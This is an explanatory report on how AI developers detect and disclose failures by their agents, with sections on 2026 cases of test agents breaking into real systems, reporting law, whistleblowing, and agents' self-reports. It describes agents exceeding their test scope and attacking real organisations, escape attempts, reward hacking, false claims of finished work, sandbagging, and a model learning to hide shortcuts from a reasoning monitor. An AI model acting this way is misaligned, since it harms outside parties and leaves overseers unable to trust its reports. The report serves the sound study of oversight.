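Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later report, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network.

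Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In October, Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.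 An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

| Failure | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When those affected heard from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, except for one that Anthropic had trouble reaching |
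| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Early October |
| A Claude model files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | 8 October |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months, and the first visa application for about four. Anthropic began notifying the organisations within three days of finding the three break-ins. It took perhaps two weeks to tell the State Department about the applications.

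Other companies took longer to report failures. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached an Australian government website for health statistics, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

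Outside testers found some of the failures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of its test in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website, in a case found by its testing partner Irregular. The site had the same name as a fictional company in the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

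The victims were a much less reliable source. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but it is a technology company with its own security team. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

### The number known depends on how hard companies look

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. The search mistakenly left out a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic found the January break-in among them.

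Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known cases again and nothing else as severe. Finding them again is only modest evidence that the method works, since the searchers already knew what those cases looked like. In late September Anthropic discovered the visa applications and the false police tip. It considers these much less severe than the break-ins, so its earlier statement may still be correct, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean there was nothing more to find.

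OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's search, which led to others. A chart of these failures by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in the summer and autumn of 2026, although the oldest known case dates from January. Some of the increase may be real, since newer models can do more on their own. A company with no disclosed cases may have well-contained models or may not have searched its records.

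The total also depends on what companies count. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of "incidents". An incident here is any step that an outside evaluator would find problematic, including a failed attempt to get round a safeguard, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Some come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one of these tests, the task could not be solved from inside the test environment, and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so a count in the tens of thousands is little evidence of how often agents break into real systems.

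### First accounts can be wrong about the cause

In July, Anthropic listed four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It said its own were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement, because the models believed everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It also said its most recent model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

Anthropic revised both points in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. When researchers reran the newest model from various points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic says its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

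A developer that had relied on the July account would have fixed its network settings and perhaps left its training alone. But waiting for a full analysis also has a downside, as the Australian case showed. The organisations affected need to know at once that someone has broken in, while other developers can wait a few weeks for a reliable explanation. Anthropic met both needs reasonably well by notifying the organisations first and publicly correcting its explanation six weeks later.

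Outside investigators can check a company's account only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine what its models had done, but only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes May, when the team saw the messages, and June, when staff let the test continue. Redwood Research says the published version omits important information that the investigators and OpenAI could not agree how to describe. Evidence about who knew what before July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

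### What the law requires

No law clearly required companies to report most of these failures. The table compares the main rules.

| | Who must report | What counts | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury after loss of control, and some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
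| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours; a new state office, DIGIT | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | Without undue delay; the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
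| White House task force, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models", not defined | Immediately; the government, with disclosure to those affected and the public | None stated |

From 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, with essentially the same definition as California's. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known cases has clearly met this definition. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Laws written for catastrophes will therefore miss smaller failures that might warn of one.

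European law is less clear about whether companies must report. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in, because it caused none of the harms listed in the Act, such as death or injury. Under European Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

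The White House task force issued its demand on 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications. In its statement, the task force insisted that notification is "not optional". It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies but cited no statute and didn't explain what would happen to a company that didn't report.

A few days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much clearer definition. Hoefer explains that it covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses. The visa applications and much of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would probably count. So the American rules with fines cover very few failures, and the federal definitions that would cover most of them have no stated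 penalty.

Reporting deadlines are also a problem because they generally run from when a company discovers an incident. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the visa applications, Anthropic would probably have met it, even though the first application was over four months old. It would probably have missed a 72-hour deadline. Such a rule can penalise a company for not reporting a failure it has found, but not for failing to look for one. Car makers with poor data links already benefit from this loophole. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some of those involved reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

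### What staff noticed

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, people at OpenAI noticed something wrong at least three times, in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, what they knew did not prevent the next step. Fear of blame is not the most obvious explanation, because the June responders investigated the alert, linked it to the test and decided that the test could continue.

Staff may have thought the behaviour was normal. OpenAI describes *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models. Staff who see models cheat every week could regard one more case as routine, as some nurses do with near misses. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals and is reviewing its procedures.

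Much less is known about Anthropic. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, which built the tests, had seen unusual activity before 23 July. They wrote that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter did not address this question. If nobody had noticed, the main remedy would be better monitoring. If someone had noticed but told no one, or told a manager who did nothing, Anthropic would also need a better reporting channel.

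### Legal protection and confidentiality

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem, and it would not cover a contractor. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

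An employee who reported the visa applications would have struggled to meet that test. California also has a general law that protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but it is hard to know whether an agent's break-in is a crime. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof of intent, and no person at OpenAI or Anthropic intended these intrusions. So the people best placed to report a new kind of failure may be unsure whether any law protects them.

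Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The EU has since extended its whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. Both are also aimed at breaches of the law, so they share some of the same weakness.

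Confidentiality agreements can deter staff from reporting failures even where the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after *Vox* exposed it and released former employees from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality terms remain. Anthropic's agreement with METR expressly permits its employees to share confidential information with the investigators, which suggests that they could not otherwise speak freely. The permission applies only to one investigation, which began after the failures had come to light and was due to last eight weeks unless both sides extended it.

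SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and inform its directors every quarter. On paper, this addresses both the fear of reporting and the sense that reporting is futile. The monthly updates resemble the replies that physicians received in the 2022 hospital study, but they will work only if they contain real information.

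### Does the evidence on rank carry over?

Rank had no consistent effect on how many reports hospital staff filed, but it may have affected whose mistakes they reported. AI companies could easily have the same problem. A junior researcher who finds that a senior colleague's training method encourages cheating would have to question work that a release depends on. An on-call engineer who stops a large test interrupts other people's research, and has to justify that if the alarm was false.

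Other features of hospitals apply less well to AI companies. Skilled AI researchers can often find another job quickly, so they should be less afraid of being fired, although owning many company shares could make it harder to leave. A wrong dose may leave no trace in the chart if the nurse says nothing about it, but AI companies have transcripts, so a failure in a recorded test remains available to anyone who searches for it later.

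Contractors may be the nearest equivalent to the most junior hospital staff. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had an obvious reason not to report their own misuse. Their colleagues may not have known about it or may have worried about their contracts.

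To test whether rank or fear matters, researchers would need to know how many failures staff at each level see and how many concerns they raise. The English health service's staff survey asks whether staff feel secure speaking up and whether they think anyone would act. If AI companies asked the same two questions and published the answers separately for junior staff, managers and contractors, outsiders could at least tell which groups distrust the reporting channels. They would still need records of failures to find out whether distrust stops people from reporting.

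### Why companies hold back

Liability is the most familiar reason not to report, and it applies to reports to regulators as well as to public databases. Hoefer adds that prosecutors could also use a candid report to establish what a company knew and when. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours for early reports. But silence also carries risks. Philadelphia's police publicly criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the false tip, and an injured party will probably be angrier if the company concealed the failure.

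Security justifies keeping some details out of a public report, but not withholding them from the organisations affected or from a regulator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned of the 20 visa applications from a State Department official. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

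Companies also worry about how governments will respond. In June, Amazon's scientists found a way to partly bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told US officials. The government then imposed export restrictions on the model, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic objected that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown. Fortune (2026) quotes Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress think tank, warning that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Anthropic still disclosed failures in July, September and October. The restrictions may have made it or its rivals more cautious about disclosing lesser findings, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

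Competition gives companies another reason to wait, because the first to disclose a failure may look worse than rivals that have said nothing. Anthropic's July report includes a comparison with OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic was aware of this. Requiring every developer to disclose failures would reduce this disadvantage. Disclosure can also help competitors make their systems safer. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts that week, and three organisations would have gone on using systems that Claude had broken into.

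## Can AI systems be relied on to report their own failures?

OpenAI and Anthropic found some of their agents' break-ins only by searching old transcripts. In everyday work, few people read the transcripts. Someone gives a coding agent a task, leaves it to work, and comes back to a short summary of what it did. If something went wrong, that summary is often the person's first chance to find out. Another agent may also continue the work from the same summary and build on any mistake in it.

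*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after that, and found that the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Because the agent had edited the code, a glance at the changes would have seemed to confirm its report.

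The researchers also compared 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They separately examined 339 such claims that agents had conceded after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success, but that share may be different for claims that nobody challenged.

### Unfinished work that agents report as finished

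In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they did it. The prompts did not pressure the models to mislead, and the files were short enough for each model to handle. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs.

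| Model | Runs | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed to have read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| All twelve models | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Overall, agents admitted about one gap in five, but the rate differed greatly between models. Opus 5 and Sol left almost the same number of reviews incomplete, yet Opus 5 admitted eight times as many. A developer who compared the two only by what they admitted would think Opus 5 was far less thorough than Sol.

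The false claims also hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test in which Fable 5.2 cheated on programming tasks much less often than earlier models. But in some cases where it did cheat, the numbers in its description of the solution differed from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders were wrong to flag cheating.

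### Research write-ups that left out the reruns

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method, devised by people, that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

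Both write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

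Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. People had to check every result, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the research. The test covered one research problem and a few models, so it doesn't show how often such write-ups mislead.

### What happened when Google's training penalised the reasoning

Epoch AI's researchers could see that the models understood the effect of the reruns because the transcripts included the models' *reasoning*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This text often reveals failures, even though nobody asks the model to report them there. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that software that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching cheating than software given only the model's actions and outputs.

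A training accident at Google suggests how a developer could lose this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning of Google's latest model as well as its solutions. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

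During the training run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good measure of cheating, then for every 1,000 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 1,260 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 112 to 459. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

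The cause is how models are trained. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a task's tests and loses one if the grader spots a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while a shortcut always passes. The grader spots 20% of shortcuts from the solution alone, and 90% if it can also read reasoning that mentions them. With these invented numbers, the average score is 0.3 for an honest attempt, 0.8 for a shortcut the reasoning doesn't mention, and 0.1 for a shortcut it does mention.

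| What the model does | Grader sees only the solution | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the grader sees only the solution, mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning does not affect the model's score, so training does not push the model to mention or hide it. When the grader can also read the reasoning, taking a shortcut without mentioning it scores highest, so training reinforces that behaviour. Honest work would score highest only if the grader caught more than 70% of unmentioned shortcuts.

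Google's results fit this account. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. But the run where the grader could see it was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run. The model in that run also still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Even so, the decline is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google says it avoids doing so.

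### How far the comparison with a nurse goes

Similarly, a hospital that disciplines nurses for errors they report themselves may receive fewer reports while just as many patients get the wrong dose.

Nurses and models stop reporting for different reasons. A nurse who keeps quiet expects to suffer for speaking up, and may start reporting again if managers credibly promise not to punish anyone. Training that penalizes a model's failure reports makes them rarer, even if the model does not fear the penalty or know that it exists. Assuring the model that it is safe to be open would therefore probably not undo the change. The developer would have to remove the penalty and retrain the model.

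Developers do have one advantage over hospitals, because they can train two copies of a model, one with a penalty and one without, and compare them on the same tasks. A hospital can't repeat a night shift to see whether a threat of discipline changed what its nurses reported.

### Rewarding a separate confession

If penalising honest accounts makes them rarer, rewarding them might make them more common. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. The method has four steps:

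1. The model answers a request as usual, and one reward model scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities.
2. A further instruction asks the model for a "confession" about that answer.
3. The model lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

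A model that cheated keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. Aviation's waiver is less generous, since it spares pilots a penalty but doesn't reward them. Confessions make failures easier to find, but they don't prevent them.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all responses, so the share of failures that the model did not confess must be higher. It would have been 22% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, and about 9% if it broke them in half.

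OpenAI tested whether a model would learn to cheat on its confessions as well as its answers. A weak model judged both in tasks that required sentences with an exact number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of them.

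Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happened because telling the truth was easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of success and cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time.

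This argument is convincing when a model confesses to something specific that a judge can check. It is much weaker when the model reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge would have to check the whole answer to verify that. If the judge could not detect an error, a false report of no errors would be rewarded as much as a true one. The problem will probably grow as models take on work that their judges cannot follow.

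Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems to help with failures a model can recognise, and much less with the rest. Users also have difficulty recognising wrong medical answers, so a developer that combined users' complaints with models' confessions could still miss many of these errors.

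### What the follow-up found

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The clearest exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, where confessions appeared to get worse. In this test, the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the confessions that appeared to miss the sandbagging, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to keep its score down. This omission is serious because a developer would respond very differently to a model that can't answer a question than to one that chooses not to.

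The researchers also gave monitoring software the confession, the reasoning, or both. In many cases, the software did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though some of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not what confessions are for. Reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession follows a fixed form. Barak and colleagues see the two as complementary, partly because confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning.

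OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power to test it. If developers went further and lowered the reward for any answer whose confession admits a failure, they would probably recreate the conditions of Google's accident, since the model would again lose points for confessing honestly.

Asking a model how it tends to behave works much worse than asking it to confess about an answer it has just given. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of their own behaviour correlated only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them about AI assistants in general gave slightly better predictions (0.16), so the models had little useful knowledge specific to themselves.

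### What to check a self-report against

Developers can check many claims against evidence that the agent did not write.

| Claim in the report | What to check |
|---|---|
| "I read every file" | The log of which files the agent opened |
| "All the tests pass" | The original tests, run again on the finished code |
| "The new method scores higher" | Every run, including discarded ones, and a fresh run by someone else |
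| "The server works now" | The server itself, after a restart |

An agent's reports have to be checked against a record that the agent cannot alter. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small coding agent tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the others. The host computer logged every change to the agent's files and reran the original tests at the end. The agent did not hide a failure in any of 36 runs, which suggests that the true rate of hidden failures is below about 8% for this model and set-up.

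Judging by the log alone, the agent appeared to have falsely claimed success nine times in the first 12 runs, which did not forbid editing the tests. In all nine cases, the agent had changed the contradictory test and disclosed this in its report. Some of these disclosures were easy to overlook, though, such as a remark that the agent had "fixed a typo" in the test. A developer needs both the log and the report to tell whether the agent disclosed a shortcut or hid it.

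Software can do some of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points better than asking the same model to find unfaithful claims without the detector. That score implies roughly 27 wrong verdicts. The detector checks only records from before the report, so it might not have caught the broken database repair, which became apparent when the user restarted the server.

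Logs are least useful when an AI system's task is to give an answer. The transcript of a medical conversation includes all the advice, but a developer would need to have a doctor review it or find out what happened to the patient to learn that the advice was wrong.

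## How can anyone estimate the failures that were never reported?

If a developer has a million medical conversations, too many for doctors to check, it can ask them to check a random sample. Because the sample is random, it should include failures that no user noticed, at roughly the rate they occur in the full million. Other methods require less reading but depend on assumptions that are harder to check.

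### Random audits

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 12 failures.

estimated failure rate = failures found ÷ conversations read = 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12%

Another sample would contain a slightly different number of failures, so the estimate has a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.21%, or about 600 to 2,100 failures in a million conversations. The precision depends mainly on how many failures the reviewers find. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either side of the estimate would take about 100 failures, which at this rate means reading about 83,000 conversations.

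Finding no failures does not prove that there are none. If the true rate were 0.1%, reviewers would still have about a 5% chance of reading 3,000 conversations without meeting a failure. A clean sample of 3,000 therefore allows a rate of nearly 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million conversations. (Dividing three by the number of conversations gives this upper limit for any clean sample.)

Reviewers can save effort by sampling where they expect failures. If 2% of conversations are medical, a random sample of 10,000 will include only about 200 of them, so doctors checking for medical errors would learn far more from a sample of medical conversations alone. But developers can only do this for kinds of failure they have already thought of.

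An audit also misses any failure that the reviewers don't recognise. If they spot only 60% of the failures they read, the 12 they found represent about 20, and the true rate is closer to 0.2%. A developer could measure the share they spot by adding known failures to the sample and counting how many they catch, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. False alarms also matter when failures are rare, because reviewers who wrongly flag one in 2,000 sound conversations would add about five false failures to a sample of 10,000.

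### Record reviews with triggers

Hospitals reduce the amount of reading by searching patients' records for *triggers*, clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion. A nurse usually looks for the triggers, and a doctor then reads the flagged records to decide whether the patient was harmed.

Reviewing patient records finds far more harm than voluntary reports do. In Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, reviewers found 498 harm events in 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Incident reports, complaints and legal claims together covered only 18 of them (3.6%). People had sent 422 reports about patients in the sample, but only 23 described harm that the reviewers had found. Most of the others presumably concerned different problems, such as near misses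 and poor communication.

Other studies report a gap of roughly the same size. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% of what triggers found. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, 21 triggers detected harm from drugs at 37 times the rate of a hospital's voluntary system.

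Triggers work well in hospitals partly because harm there is common. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies, two-thirds of which did not report how well the triggers predicted harm. The available figures suggest that the most widely used tool flags 86.6% of records with harm and passes over 68.2% of records without harm. The table applies these percentages to a hospital where 30% of patients are harmed and to a chatbot that fails in 0.12% of conversations.

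| | Hospital | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Records with harm or failure | 300 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 260 | 1,039 |
| Wrongly flagged | 223 | 317,618 |
| Real cases among those flagged | 54% | 0.3% |

The hospital's doctors would find harm in about half the records they opened, while the chatbot's reviewers would have to read about 300 flagged conversations to find each failure. AI developers therefore need much more specific triggers. A message like "you told me it was safe" is a better clue than an annoyed tone. Software can also do some of the reading. For example, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged.

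Triggers cannot reveal harm that left no trace in the record. Good record-keeping can make a hospital look worse, because reviewers can find more of the harm that occurred. *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* reports about 160 harm events per 100 stays in Portuguese medical wards and notes that differences between studies may partly reflect the quality of documentation. A chatbot with memory of past conversations could likewise appear to fail more often than one without it, because users would have more chances to mention what happened after they took its advice.

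### Overlap between two channels

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many failures two reporting channels both missed.

Suppose a feedback button brings in reports of 200 failures, a monitoring program detects 150, and 30 appear in both.

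estimated failures = first channel × second channel ÷ overlap = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The monitor caught 30 of the 200 failures that users reported, or 15%. If it also caught 15% of the failures that users didn't report, its 150 detections imply a total of 1,000 failures. The two channels found 320 different failures between them, so both would have missed the other 680. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used an equivalent formula to estimate unreported deaths from official and church records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate that the existing record includes between 62% and 81% of migrants' deaths on that route.

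The calculation assumes that failures found through one channel are no more likely than others to be found through the second. This is rarely true of AI failures, because users and software can both easily detect an offensive reply, while both can miss a subtle medical error. The table shows how the same reports could come from 3,100 failures instead of 1,000.

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All failures |
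|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Reported by users | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Detected by the monitor | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| In both channels | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 100 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Most of the failures reported through both channels are obvious ones, which makes each channel seem more thorough than it is. Here the developer could get the right answer by estimating obvious and subtle failures separately, but it would have to know in advance which failures were subtle.

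Channels can also overlap too little. A customer who has pressed a feedback button may not open a support ticket as well. If this cut the overlap between two channels from 30 to 15, the estimate would double to 2,000. The estimate also rises if two reports of the same failure are mistaken for reports of different failures.

Public health researchers who use the method take dependence between sources seriously, but can only partly address it. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, points out that a doctor who knows the police and labour inspectors are involved is more likely to record the death as work-related. With only two sources, researchers can't directly test for such links. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources,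 but found only one study that had used three.

The Dutch hospital data allow a rough check of the method against a fuller count. Staff had reported 10 of the harm events and patients had reported 9, with one event reported by both. The formula gives an estimate of 90 events, but the reviewers had found 498. Chance could easily explain an error this large, because even if staff and patients had reported independently, there was only about a one-in-six chance that both would report at least one of the same events. With no overlap, the formula would have given no estimate. The method needs a reasonably large overlap to give useful estimates.

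*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture-recapture to incomplete activity logs from AI agents. In a test where the software that forwarded the logs crashed and restarted, the method usually gave a reliable count when it also used a record of what the agents had changed by the end. Without this record, it almost always failed, presumably because the two remaining logs lost entries in the same crashes. In simulations, it also failed when the logs were more likely to lose some kinds of action than others, and nothing in the results revealed the error. A developer therefore has to examine how its reporting channels work before trusting the estimate.

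Capture-recapture can also estimate how many failures the reviewers in a random audit overlook. If two doctors read the same conversations and find 12 and 10 failures, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with the harder case in which nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found, and explains that recording this overlap should make estimates more precise. But two doctors with similar training may miss the same errors, in which case 15 is too low.

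### How quickly repeat reports arrive

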